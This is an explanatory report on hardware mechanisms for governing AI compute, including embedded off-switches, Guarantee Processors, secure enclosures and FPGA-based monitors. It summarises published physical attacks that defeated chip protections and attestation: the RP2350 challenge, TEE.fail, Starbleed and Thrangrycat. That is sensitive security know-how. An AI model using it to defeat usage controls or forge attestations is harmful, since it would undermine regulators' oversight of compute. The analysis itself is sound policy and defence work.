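| | Embedded off-switch | Guarantee Processor | Firmware-based licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
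| Fixed at manufacture | Signature check, public key, counter and the logic that stops the chip | Processor hardware and its start-up protections | The chip's existing circuits and start-up protections |
| Can change after sale | Decisions about which licences to sign | The rules, the way the processor checks them, and the list of approvers | Licensing decisions and the licensing firmware |
| Who authorises changes | The holder of the licence key | A set number of named parties | The regulator for licences; the chipmaker for firmware |
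| Rules about the workload | Only through evidence from outside the chip | Checked on the device, as far as the software allows | Simple usage limits at first; finer ones through updates |

These designs could be introduced in sequence. Petrie intends the licences and approval process to stay almost the same when hardware replaces firmware, so a regulator could gain experience with the firmware version first. Ansari suggests a different sequence, using the performance counters on existing chips for domestic regulation in the near term and enclosed Guarantee Processors for international verification.

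Ansari also compares the two hardware designs. The off-switch benefits from its thousands of independent blocks, but they are spread across the chip with no single protective boundary around them. A single Guarantee Processor is easier to enclose, but the whole control fails if an attacker defeats it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data passed through such a processor.

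### What the off-switch depends on

The off-switch moves much of the security problem from the chip to the authoriser's private key. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Backups reduce that risk, but each one is another copy that could be stolen. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups in different places, storing keys in specialised hardware, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign licences.

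Petrie also suggests giving each batch of chips a different key, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all. With the public key in mask ROM, each new key would require a mask change, and chips already sold would keep the public key that matches the stolen private key.

Having thousands of blocks helps against an attacker who must defeat them one at a time, but if the blocks are identical, they all contain the same design mistakes. Petrie would therefore mix several designs, with different signature algorithms and some blocks that need no cryptography. Each extra design adds circuitry to test, and a flaw could also block a legitimate owner's authorised use. Petrie expects chipmakers to manage that risk with the methods they already use for other circuits, but they could not fix a faulty block in a chip already sold.

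The blocks also protect only the logic they control. If a useful path through the chip bypasses them, an owner could compute without a licence. Petrie therefore calls for an audit of the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computation and data. Outsiders who want to rely on the off-switch would also have to examine how the chip was made and how the keys got into it.

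### What anyone has built so far

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a working chip with embedded security blocks. Petrie's paper is a design study. Its size figures come from published circuits that other researchers designed for other purposes, and it reports no test of a complete block. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches, and the more general idea of disabling chips remotely by withholding licences, as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes.

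Petrie and Peter Drotos have since published a code repository titled "Security Block Architecture", which Ma and Forzani cited in July 2026. A repository can help others examine or build a design, but it is not evidence that a chip has been manufactured. Ma and Forzani's own throttling circuits exist only in simulation. Their threat model assumes that an attacker cannot alter the hardware on the chip, so their results do not show how well the circuits would withstand a hostile owner.

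Petrie and Aarne mention a partial prototype from the flexHEG project, a device that measures an accelerator's power use in detail from outside the chip. These measurements could help identify the type of workload, but the device is much simpler than the Guarantee Processor they describe. They estimate that designing an open-source version of that processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, not counting the enclosure or most of the software for checking workloads.

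## What can someone with physical access still do to a fixed chip?

A chip's owner can open the server, attach instruments to the circuit board and, with enough money, work on the silicon itself. People who attack chips this way generally have one of four aims, and fixed wiring seriously hinders only one of them.

Some attackers want to read a secret, such as the private key that a chip uses to sign attestations. They may try to image the memory that holds the key, or infer the key from side effects such as the chip's timing or power use (a side-channel attack). Wiring a key in permanently does not hide it. Mask ROM is a particularly poor place to store a key because its contents are part of the chip's pattern. Engineers usually consider antifuses much harder to read.

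Other attackers try to cause a momentary error while a check runs, so that a signature check passes when it should fail. The chip may show no change afterwards. A fixed-function circuit has no instructions to skip, but it can still read or compute a wrong value. Petrie and Aarne mention the common defence of repeating important steps and looking for inconsistencies.

Fixed wiring helps most against an attacker who wants to alter the circuit, because that means changing microscopic connections in each chip separately.

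Finally, an attacker can leave the chip intact and bypass it by interfering with the parts around it. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres. They suggest that components could compare identifiers and not operate in new combinations. But a chip's internal wiring cannot protect data once it has been sent to another chip.

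Petrie's off-switch avoids part of this problem because its main design stores no secret and its thousands of blocks limit what an attacker gains by defeating one.

### Raspberry Pi's challenge

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, launched the RP2350, a microcontroller (a small processor that manufacturers build into other devices). The chip has secure boot and keeps keys in antifuse memory. The company offered $10,000 to the first person to retrieve a secret from that memory within a month. Nobody succeeded, so Raspberry Pi doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

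Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* (January 2025) reports four valid entries, each of which earned $20,000 from the company. Hextree, a security firm Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found another weakness. All five findings involved physical access.

| Who found it | Outcome | Could owners protect existing chips, as of January 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | The chip started with debugging allowed, whatever its antifuses specified, which exposed the secret | No |
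| Marius Muench | The chip ran unsigned code, which could read the secret | Yes, by turning off a restart feature |
| Kévin Courdesses | The signature check accepted unsigned firmware | No |
| IOActive, a security company | Antifuse bits became readable in pairs, though not yet one by one | Yes, against the current form of the attack, by storing secrets in a different pattern |
| Hextree | Protected memory became readable and writable | Yes, by giving up firmware updates over USB |

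Raspberry Pi did not publish what the attacks cost, but it lowered its estimate of the cost and complexity of laser attacks after Courdesses built his own equipment on a limited budget. Muench said his entry took several months and involved many dead ends. Raspberry Pi expected to address the two flaws that had no remedy in a later version of the chip, and has since released a revision called the A4.

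Cullen's result is the most relevant to fixed-function circuits because he attacked a small circuit that runs no program. The circuit reads the chip's security settings at start-up, and he disturbed its power. Its designers had included a defence against power disturbances, but the defence had a weakness. Muench's attack exploited the chip's permanent start-up code. Neither attack required changing anything that was fixed at the factory.

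These results do not show what it would cost to attack an AI chip, which has smaller features and a far more complicated structure. According to Raspberry Pi, IOActive's technique is believed to work on all antifuse memories, although IOActive had not yet tested it on other designs. Anyone designing a governance scheme that relies on a secret stored in antifuses would need to know whether that is true.

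### TEE.fail and the connection to memory

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes trusted execution environments as a separation of roles in which a cloud provider runs the chip, a processor maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone running the machine could break this separation cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they observed traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted a key that underpins Intel's attestation. The machines they attacked had fully trusted status.

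With that key, they could sign reports for programs that ran without any protection. They also ran AI workloads outside the protected environment and still passed Nvidia's confidential-computing attestation by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. On AMD processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, although earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the processors' memory encryption by updating their microcode, the updateable code inside a processor. Intel's older consumer version resisted this class of attack, but Intel has discontinued it, partly because of its performance, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for having organisations vouch for protected machines. *TEE Anchor* therefore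 considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes.

The attackers did not need to alter the encryption engine, a fixed circuit that worked as Intel had designed it. Intel had given up some protection so that servers could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory, compared with 512 megabytes in the consumer version. Because the circuit is fixed, Intel cannot improve it in processors already sold.

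Both chipmakers consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations. This position is defensible if customers trust the cloud company to guard its buildings, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects that company.

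Chuang and colleagues report that some services now try to verify that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. A regulator could do the same for data centres it trusts, but a smuggled chip will not be in one of them.

### Why the cost per chip matters

A usage control can survive the defeat of a single chip, since frontier training needs thousands. The important quantity is the cost of defeating all of them:

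total cost = one-off cost of developing the attack + (number of chips × cost per chip)

Suppose an attack costs $2 million to develop and the attacker wants to break 10,000 chips. The total is $102 million if each chip takes $10,000 of work, but $2.5 million if each takes $50. News reports would say that someone had broken the chip in either case.

Time can limit an attack as much as money can. If one machine took a day to alter a chip, ten machines would need 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, to alter 10,000 chips. By then, many of the chips might be too old for frontier work. Petrie and Aarne add that the success rate and the availability of equipment affect whether an attack can scale. An attacker who ruins half the chips has to buy twice as many.

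The need for secrecy further limits the scale of an attack. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company hiding an attack from its own government would involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might become a whistleblower. If inspectors check chips at random, the company could alter only as many as it could plausibly report lost, unless the alterations were hard to detect. A state that has openly abandoned a treaty would face neither limit, and might assign thousands of experts to the work.

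### Ansari's three tiers of adversary

Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers and sets a different standard of protection for each.

Tier 1 consists of companies that want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties. Ansari expects them mostly to look for weak firmware protections, disguise their workloads or exploit mistakes in the licence check. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can address much of this.

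Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state groups in countries that tolerate them. They could realistically use commercial equipment to infer keys from power use or to disturb a licence check, but only on selected chips. Ansari thinks this is a problem for Petrie's off-switch, because its budget of about 40,000 transistors per block looks tight once designers add detectors for disturbances and circuitry to mask side channels. Smart cards and payment terminals need these protections, which take up considerable area on their chips. The RP2350 from Raspberry Pi supports his concern, since its detectors missed enough voltage disturbances to leave attacks feasible.

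Tier 3 consists of states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. They can edit circuits and reverse-engineer whole chips, but Ansari considers it economically implausible even for them to do this to thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a state compromising the supply chain, which would affect an entire production run.

He concludes from this that protection does not have to be perfect. For the first two tiers, getting around the control should cost more than complying with it. For states, he relies on tamper evidence, which inspectors could look for by cutting open sample chips or comparing a site's chips with a registry.

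Petrie and Aarne suggest detecting physical tampering by adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors already use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres typically have cameras already. Attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doing so on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing would probably be difficult.

Hobbyists can carry out the TEE.fail attack for under $1,000, so any company could afford it. This weakens the part of Ansari's scheme that treats companies as mainly a software threat. Fear of discovery might still stop a company, so even in Tier 1 deterrence may depend more on inspections and whistleblowers than on the cost of the attack.

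### When one key is worth many chips

Ansari argues that physical attacks do not scale. This argument is strongest when the attacker must repeat the work on every chip, as when trying to rewire the off-switch, but it may not hold for an attacker who extracts a key.

The key that Chuang and colleagues took from one Intel machine could sign false attestations for any processor. The risk was even more concentrated in Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all shared one master key. By attacking a single machine, they obtained that key and, with it, the whole network's confidential data. In both cases, the attack cost very little per affected machine.

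The number of chips for which someone can fake reports with one stolen key depends on what the recipient of the reports will accept. If a regulator accepts any key the chipmaker has vouched for, one stolen key could be used to fake reports for a whole data centre. If the regulator keeps a register and expects each chip to send its own report, signed with its own key, a stolen key can be used to fake reports for only one chip. Location checks that follow this rule would force a smuggler to extract a key from every smuggled chip, and Ansari's argument about scale would apply again.

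Tamper evidence also has less value when the attacker wants a key. An inspector who finds a damaged chip a year later can revoke its key, but cannot undo the false reports that the owner signed with it in the meantime. A seal on the processor alone would also not reveal an attack on the connection to memory, which leaves the processor unaltered, so the protected boundary would have to include the memory.

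Ansari's standard therefore suits a control that an attacker must defeat one chip at a time, in places inspectors can visit. A key that other machines rely on needs protection that stops an attacker before they can read it.

### Protection from the chip's own structure

Modern manufacturing provides some protection without any special effort. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip features are shrinking, the number of metal layers is growing, and makers increasingly combine several pieces of silicon in one package. These trends make it harder for an attacker to find and reach a particular security circuit, but they also make it harder for a defender to find a hidden malicious circuit.

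Attackers' tools are improving. Electron microscopes that can image a chip and ion-beam machines that can modify one are getting cheaper, and machine learning has helped side-channel attacks defeat established defences. Chipmakers cannot simply suppress these tools, because factories need the same methods to find out why their chips fail.

### Enclosures that detect an opening

A secure enclosure puts a protective boundary around the hardware. It can surround one chip, a circuit board, a server tray, a rack or, in Petrie and Aarne's extreme example, an entire data centre. A larger enclosure is quicker to introduce because it needs less tailoring to a particular chip. But it has more surface to defend, and an attacker who opens it gains access to everything inside.

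Repairs are another difficulty, because an enclosure is more secure if nobody can ever reopen it, even to replace a failed chip. Petrie and Aarne cite a 54-day training run at Meta on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which was interrupted 466 times. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. One solution could be to seal spare chips in with the others, so that the group keeps working after a few failures. This would be easier in systems where chips connect through central switches than in a grid such as Google's, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

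Some enclosures contain a sensing mesh, a fine pattern of conductors embedded in the walls. A circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through it. Other designs fill the enclosure with radio waves and monitor how they reflect. Additional sensors can detect unusual temperatures, voltages, radiation or laser light. All of these need power, so the enclosure needs a battery or other supply even while the chip is in transit.

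An enclosure can also protect a key without a battery by serving as the key's source. Tiny manufacturing variations make each enclosure slightly different, and a circuit can turn measurements of these differences into a key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. If someone damages the enclosure, the measurements change and the chip can no longer reproduce the key or decrypt anything that depends on it.

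The method might take seconds to produce the key, so stopping a fast attack could also require active sensors, which respond in milliseconds. The key also passes through ordinary circuits whenever the chip uses it, and an attacker who reached those circuits without damaging the enclosure might be able to read the key.

To stop a chip from working after tampering, the key must protect something the chip cannot run without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker would need only one usable copy of that firmware to unlock all the attacker's chips, and that a single rogue employee of the chipmaker could leak it. The enclosures would then offer little protection against mass evasion, even if each had its own key.

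### Erasing keys or disabling the chip

If the aim is to protect data, a device only has to erase its secrets when it detects that it has been opened, but someone also has to learn of the attack so that nobody trusts the device again. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could regularly send an "all OK" signal, and that investigators could follow up when a signal is missing.

To enforce a usage limit, the device has to disable the chip, because an attacker who wants free use of it may not care about its keys. The device could use a destructive voltage surge, which designers could add to existing boards, or antifuses spread throughout the chip, which would have to be part of the original design. Researchers have also proposed a thin reactive layer that would destroy the chip with heat.

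False alarms could make such responses expensive. If each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster had a false alarm once every ten years on average, the cluster would lose about 1,000 chips a year, or nearly three a day. Designers could make the sensors less sensitive, but that might let more attacks go undetected.

### What FIPS 140 Level 4 requires

The main public benchmark for this kind of protection is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that perform cryptography. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, the current version from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets four levels of security. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide to the standard, summarises their physical requirements:

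- Level 1 requires ordinary production-quality components.
- Level 2 adds evidence of tampering and prevents people from seeing how the device works inside.
- Level 3 adds a strong enclosure that detects tampering at covers and doors and erases unprotected secrets.
- Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. The device must also withstand abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults.

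IBM's 4770 is a Level 4 plug-in card that banks and other organisations can use to protect keys. According to IBM's *4770 Data Sheet*, the card destroys its secrets and permanently stops working when it detects tampering, and this protection is active from the time of manufacture. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates the card at Level 4 overall under the previous version of the standard and expires on 21 September 2026.

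Petrie and Aarne counted only four products at this level in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them.

The levels are qualitative. A Level 4 certificate shows that a device has certain protections and has passed certain tests, but not how much it would cost to defeat one device or a thousand. For a usage control, a regulator would need both the certificate and an estimate of that cost.

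### Sealing a chip that gives off 1,200 watts

Level 4 cards are much easier to seal than AI chips because they produce little heat. IBM lists a maximum draw of about 23 watts for the 4769, a related card. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about 50 times as much.

The boundary could go between the chip and its cooler, but it would then have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. It could instead surround both, which means letting air or liquid through. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensing to detect changes in its shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so no pipe would have to cross the boundary.

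These are design ideas. O'Gara and colleagues point out that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on the high-performance chips used for AI training, and they warn that outside researchers may struggle to run such tests without help from AI chip designers.

### Could a state defeat the best enclosures?

Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to get around, but that states can probably do it. They find it hard to estimate what each additional device would cost a state that already had a working method. There is little public evidence because makers of these enclosures disclose little about their defences, and any government that has defeated one has good reason to keep it secret.

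This uncertainty matters more for some uses than others. If each device is expensive to open, an enclosure could still prevent a state from freeing thousands of chips, though the state could open a few. But the same enclosure would not protect a key valuable enough to justify the cost of opening one device.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting what an attacker gains from each success. Releasing new generations of chips frequently would force attackers to start again, if designers fixed the previous generation's weaknesses. Variety among chips would also help, because a method that defeated one design would work on only a fraction of them. One way they propose to create that variety is to build key parts of the chip from reconfigurable logic, but this would give up some of the permanence that made fixed wiring attractive.

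## Would an FPGA be a weaker or a stronger base?

Anyone who can load a new bitstream into an FPGA can replace its circuit, including any usage control built into it, whereas the wiring of a finished ASIC is permanent. But reconfigurable logic lets people other than the manufacturer choose, inspect and repair the circuit after the chip has left the factory. Whether this makes up for the lost permanence depends on whether the control must withstand the chip's owner, its maker or both.

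### Protecting the bitstream

An FPGA does not protect its configuration by default. Someone with access to the chip can read the circuit or load another one, as Coughlin, Cusack and colleagues (2019) point out in *Breaking the Trust Dependence on Third Party Processes for Reconfigurable Secure Hardware*. An owner could therefore escape a usage control by loading a design without it.

Manufacturers therefore build bitstream protection into the chip. *JustSTART* (2024), a study of FPGAs from the American company Xilinx (now part of AMD), distinguishes confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read the design, from authenticity, which means that the chip rejects an altered design. Breaking confidentiality lets an attacker copy the design, while breaking authenticity lets the attacker change it, for example by inserting a hardware trojan, according to *A Cautionary Note on Protecting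 Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022). A usage control depends mostly on authenticity, since its design could be public so long as the owner cannot alter it.

Someone also has to hold the key that signs or encrypts new bitstreams. Coughlin and colleagues argue that attackers will focus on the organisation that holds it. Companies have leaked passwords and even secure boot keys, and governments can order a company to hand over its secrets. Signed firmware has the same weakness, but a thief with a firmware key cannot change the chip's wired circuits, whereas a thief with a bitstream key could replace the circuit that checks licences.

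### Thrangrycat

Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, uses an FPGA in the secure boot hardware of many of its routers, switches and firewalls. In May 2019 Red Balloon Security disclosed a flaw in this hardware under the name Thrangrycat. According to the company's *Thrangrycat* (2019), an attacker could alter the FPGA's bitstream to make lasting changes to the Trust Anchor module, the root of trust in these products, and could then defeat secure boot and block future updates.

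According to Cisco's security advisory (2019), an attacker needed administrator rights, access to the device's operating system, and an exploit written for that particular model. CERT-EU's *Thrangrycat* (2019), an advisory from the European Union's cybersecurity service, warned that the attack might also work from a remote network if combined with a second flaw. Cisco knew of no malicious use. According to Tenable's *Thrangrycat*, Cisco publicly disputed that the flaw affected the Trust Anchor. Cisco's own advisory, however, acknowledged that an attacker could tamper with the secure boot check.

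The need for administrator rights protected most of Cisco's customers, but it would not protect a usage control, because the owner of an AI chip is usually also its administrator.

Cisco could at least repair devices it had already sold. Most repairs required reprogramming a low-level component on the customer's premises, and a failure during the process could leave the device unusable. In November 2019, six months after the disclosure, some fixes were still unreleased, and Cisco expected them in December or January. As with firmware updates, the repairs help only if the owner wants to install them.

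### Starbleed

In April 2020, researchers in Germany reported a more fundamental flaw, called Starbleed, in Xilinx's 7-series and older Virtex-6 FPGAs, which together made up a large part of the Xilinx FPGAs then in use. An attacker with access to the protected bitstream could read it, modify it and gain complete control of the chip, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020). Christof Paar, one of the researchers, said an attack might not even require physical access.

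Only replacing the chip removes the flaw. Ender, Moradi and Paar accordingly called their paper *The Unpatchable Silicon*.

The flaw was permanent because it was in the circuit that decrypts and checks bitstreams. That circuit has to work before the chip has loaded a bitstream, so it cannot be part of the reconfigurable logic. It is fixed silicon, as permanent as the wiring of an ASIC. A new bitstream can therefore repair flaws in the reconfigurable logic but not in this circuit.

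The researchers told Xilinx about Starbleed in September 2019, and SecurityWeek reported that the company's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips were not vulnerable to it. But *JustSTART* later described a different flaw in those newer chips that let an attacker get past the signature check on bitstreams.

A mistake of this kind does more damage in an FPGA than in an ASIC. If the start-up code of an AI ASIC accepts the wrong firmware, the attacker controls the firmware, but a wired licence check still works. In an FPGA, the licence check is part of the bitstream, so an attacker can remove it along with the rest of the design if the configuration circuit accepts the wrong bitstream.

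### A device that keeps its own key

Coughlin and colleagues propose a way to avoid relying on a company to guard the signing key. Their FPGA creates the key itself and never reveals it:

1. In a trusted facility, the new device generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The device signs one initial configuration with the private key, which it then keeps in its own protected storage.
3. It writes the public key into the fixed secure boot hardware, which from then on accepts only configurations signed with the private key.
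4. To update the device, someone sends a new configuration to the circuit already running on it. That circuit applies a policy and signs the update only if it meets the policy.

The manufacturer never has the signing key, so nobody can steal it from the manufacturer or order the manufacturer to hand it over. Even the company that set up the device can change it only by following its update policy. Coughlin and colleagues' examples of policies include requiring a developer's signature, a PIN from the user, or both. A device can also block all updates by discarding its own key, which makes its configuration about as permanent as an ASIC's.

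This arrangement suits governance in one respect, because the parties to an agreement could settle in advance how the circuit may change. They could, for instance, require approval from three of five named bodies, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for the Guarantee Processor. Whoever sets up the device can also choose who vouches for its attestations. Coughlin and colleagues contrast this with Intel's protected environments, whose attestations only Intel could vouch for. Two states that do not trust each other's chipmakers might prefer to give this role to a body they run jointly.

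The scheme has only been shown with compromises. Coughlin and colleagues built it on a Xilinx chip that combines a conventional processor with FPGA logic. The FPGA logic could not access most of the other components, so software on the processor had to generate the keys and write the updates. This increased the risk of exposing the keys, a risk the researchers considered acceptable in a trusted facility. They also assumed that the manufacturer set up the device honestly, and they left design bugs and side-channel attacks out of scope.

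A year before Starbleed, they argued that the weak point was how companies handled keys and that the protection hardware was sound. Their scheme removes the key-handling problem but still depends entirely on that hardware being sound.

Researchers have continued to work on trusted execution for FPGAs, partly because cloud companies now rent them out. *WADJET* (2026) deals with authorising whole jobs on chips that combine a processor with FPGA logic, and cites earlier systems from 2021 and 2024 for machines that pair a processor with an FPGA. Authorising a job is close to what offline licensing would require, but these systems mainly protect a customer from the machine's operator rather than serve a regulator.

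### Why Huang chose an FPGA for Precursor

The hardware engineer Andrew Huang, known as bunnie, designed a pocket-sized computer called Precursor for tasks such as secure messaging and storing cryptocurrency. It runs on an FPGA instead of a ready-made processor. Huang wanted people to have evidence that they could trust their computer, and he thinks users of ordinary chips have little choice but to take the maker's word.

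*What is a System-on-Chip (SoC)*, a post on Bunnie Huang's site Bunnie Studios, describes how much of a modern chip is unaccounted for. Designers leave in spare logic, debugging circuits and abandoned features because switching a circuit off is much cheaper than adding one later. Even within the design team, most people don't know about some of these. Huang calls them "dark matter" and worries that the same leftovers may be in hundreds of millions of devices.

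Precursor's users can instead compile the processor from published source code, as bunnie explained in *Introducing... Precursor* (2020). They can inspect the resulting bitstream with readily available tools, while few people can verify a finished ASIC without destroying it. If someone finds a mistake in the processor's logic, an update can correct it.

An FPGA also makes it harder for a dishonest factory to aim a trojan at a particular function, because the factory makes a generic grid without knowing which circuit it will hold or where each part will go. The FPGA "delays the binding of the CPU core to the hardware", according to the abstract for Huang's talk *Precursor*. Precursor's users can make this harder still by feeding a random number into the program that arranges the circuit, so that each device has its own layout.

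Petrie and Aarne list similar advantages for a Guarantee Processor built on an FPGA. Anyone could audit its configuration. The grid's repeated structure might make physical irregularities easier to spot than in an ASIC. If several versions of a configuration do the same job with different arrangements of logic, many kinds of trojan become impractical. O'Gara and colleagues suggest, for the same reason, that reconfigurable logic could provide variety among chips.

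### Whom these advantages help

Huang's arguments assume that the person configuring the device wants it to be trustworthy. That is true of Precursor, which protects its owner, but letting the owner of an AI chip compile a new processor would defeat a usage control.

The advantages would have to go to someone else, such as a regulator or the other party to a treaty. Each side could compile the monitor from the same source code and check that it got the same bitstream. Random layouts would complicate this, because two devices with different layouts have different bitstreams. Huang notes that Precursor's builds are otherwise reproducible, so inspectors could probably still compare bitstreams if they knew the random number for each device.

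Auditing a bitstream also shows only what the chip should be running. An inspector needs evidence that the chip has loaded that bitstream. Some of that evidence comes from the FPGA's fixed circuits, which nobody can compile from source. A trojan in those circuits could undermine any design, however carefully people had checked it.

The FPGA supply chain has its own risks, including shortages and compromised security. Kidd, Lee and Schneier (2025) examine them in *Securing a Silicon Pathway* for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks* adds that Chinese involvement in the supply chain is increasing, and that companies will keep putting short-term costs first unless the US government intervenes.

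Precursor's FPGA belongs to the 7-series, which Starbleed affects. In Bunnie Studios' *Evaluating Precursor’s Hardware Security*, Huang explains that he used it anyway because he prefers a device with well-understood weaknesses. Researchers had studied the 7-series for years, down to its individual logic gates, without reporting any secret access modes or hidden stores of keys. Huang concedes that, because of Starbleed, Precursor's resistance to tampering is only as good as the glue over parts of its circuit board.

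That is a reasonable choice for an owner who will notice a broken seal and stop trusting the device, but it would be a poor one for a chip that has to resist tampering by its owner, who could break the seal and keep using it.

### What reconfigurable logic costs

The standard comparison of FPGAs and ASICs comes from Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose, who measured the same circuits on 90-nanometre chips of both types in the mid-2000s. According to the summary in *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025), the FPGA versions had delays three to four times as long and used 5 to 14 times as much power. Kuon and Rose also found that FPGA circuits made only of logic blocks took up, on average, 35 times as much area as the ASIC versions.

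Most of the delay in an FPGA comes from the connections between logic blocks, which pass through many programmable switches. *Pipeline Stage Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations* (2025) reports that signals in realistic designs often spend two to five times as long travelling between logic blocks as inside them. An ASIC's designer can place related circuits side by side and join them with a direct wire.

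Huang's estimate for a whole product is similar. He thinks an FPGA costs perhaps 50 times as much as an equivalent ready-made chip and has a clock 5 to 10 times slower.

Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria (2026), in *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability*, modelled the carbon emissions from manufacturing and using FPGAs and ASICs that delivered the same performance. For a single application, the FPGA's emissions were 164% higher than the ASIC's. For five applications in succession, they were 46% lower, because one FPGA could serve all five while each application needed a new ASIC.

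Likewise, an FPGA is an expensive way to enforce a usage control whose rules never change, but if the rules change often enough to require new circuits, replacing ASICs could cost more. Sudarshan and colleagues also put the typical working life of FPGAs at 12 to 15 years, compared with two to eight for ASICs and GPUs, so an FPGA-based monitor might outlast several generations of the chips it checks.

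### A monitor, but not an accelerator

These costs make it unrealistic to build the AI chip itself from FPGA logic. Leading accelerators are already about as large as a factory can print in one piece. Suppose someone rebuilt one from FPGA logic blocks alone, using the same manufacturing technology:

- at 35 times the area, the design would fill about 35 FPGAs of the same size
- at a quarter of the speed, it would take 35 × 4 = 140 of them to do the same work in the same time

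Hard-wired arithmetic blocks would reduce that number, but the gap would probably still be large. Sudarshan and colleagues also allow for several FPGAs per ASIC in their model when the ASIC is very large or very fast.

A separate monitor can be much slower than the chip it watches. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts this as an advantage of putting governance functions on an auxiliary processor. It estimates that adding one to existing chips or servers, with a tamper-proof enclosure, would take one to three years. NCC Group's *FPGAs security through obscurity* mentions clients that already use FPGAs for a related job, protecting the firmware of other machines.

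How well an FPGA would work depends on what the monitor does. Checking signatures and counting operations takes little logic, but repeating part of the accelerator's work as a spot check takes far more. Petrie and Aarne want roughly the computing power of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 main processing units. By the calculation above, FPGA logic blocks would need nearly three-quarters of the Blackwell chip's own area to match that (140 ÷ 192 ≈ 0.73), so an FPGA used for spot checks would have to rely on hard-wired arithmetic circuits.

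The monitor also has to keep up with the data. Petrie and Aarne give approximate rates for the H100:

| Connection | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Chip to its memory | 3,000 gigabytes |
| Chip to nearby chips, over NVLink | 900 gigabytes |
| Chip towards the wider network | 128 gigabytes |

An FPGA is most plausible in the bottom row, where the traffic is slowest, but a monitor there captures the least information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says of network taps, which copy passing data, that tapping the connection between a chip and its memory would be very difficult, while a tap between servers is easier to install but gives less insight. At 100 gigabytes a second, a tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the device would have to sample the data or process it on the spot.

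Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker could also disconnect a separate monitor more easily than one built into the AI chip, or divert chips before anyone adds the monitor. They suggest having the monitor replace the network card, so that disconnecting the monitor would also cut the chip off from its cluster. Losing that connection would limit large training runs more than work on a single server.

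*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving the monitor to the edge of the data centre, where a gateway computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of all data entering or leaving. The operator keeps the data, and an inspector can later demand the records behind randomly chosen fingerprints. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of revealing it. Passive optical splitters let the operator confirm that the inspector receives only fingerprints.

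In this design, neither side has to trust a processor that the other relies on. Each can pick a device it trusts, so the choice between an ASIC and an FPGA matters less. But the gateway can only make it hard to get the results of a secret computation out of the building. Unlike an off-switch inside the chip, it cannot stop the computation itself.

### Between an ASIC and an FPGA

Unlike the usual kind of FPGA, an antifuse FPGA can be configured only once. It stores its configuration in connections that start open and that a high voltage closes permanently. The buyer configures the chip, so the factory never sees the design. The configured chip is about as permanent as an ASIC, so nobody can load another circuit or repair a flawed one.

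A flash FPGA stores its configuration in on-chip memory that keeps its contents without power. It doesn't have to load a bitstream from another chip each time it starts, which removes one opportunity to intercept the bitstream. But the memory can be rewritten, so the device still has to check who is sending an update. Both types generally hold less logic than the largest conventional FPGAs, which would be a serious drawback for a monitor that analyses workloads but a minor one for a licence check.

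Other designs put a block of FPGA logic inside an ASIC. Achronix, which sells such blocks, promotes this approach for military customers in *Defense and Hardware Assurance*. According to the company, customers can change sensitive circuits as new threats appear, and can add them very late or even in the field, so that most of the supply chain never handles them.

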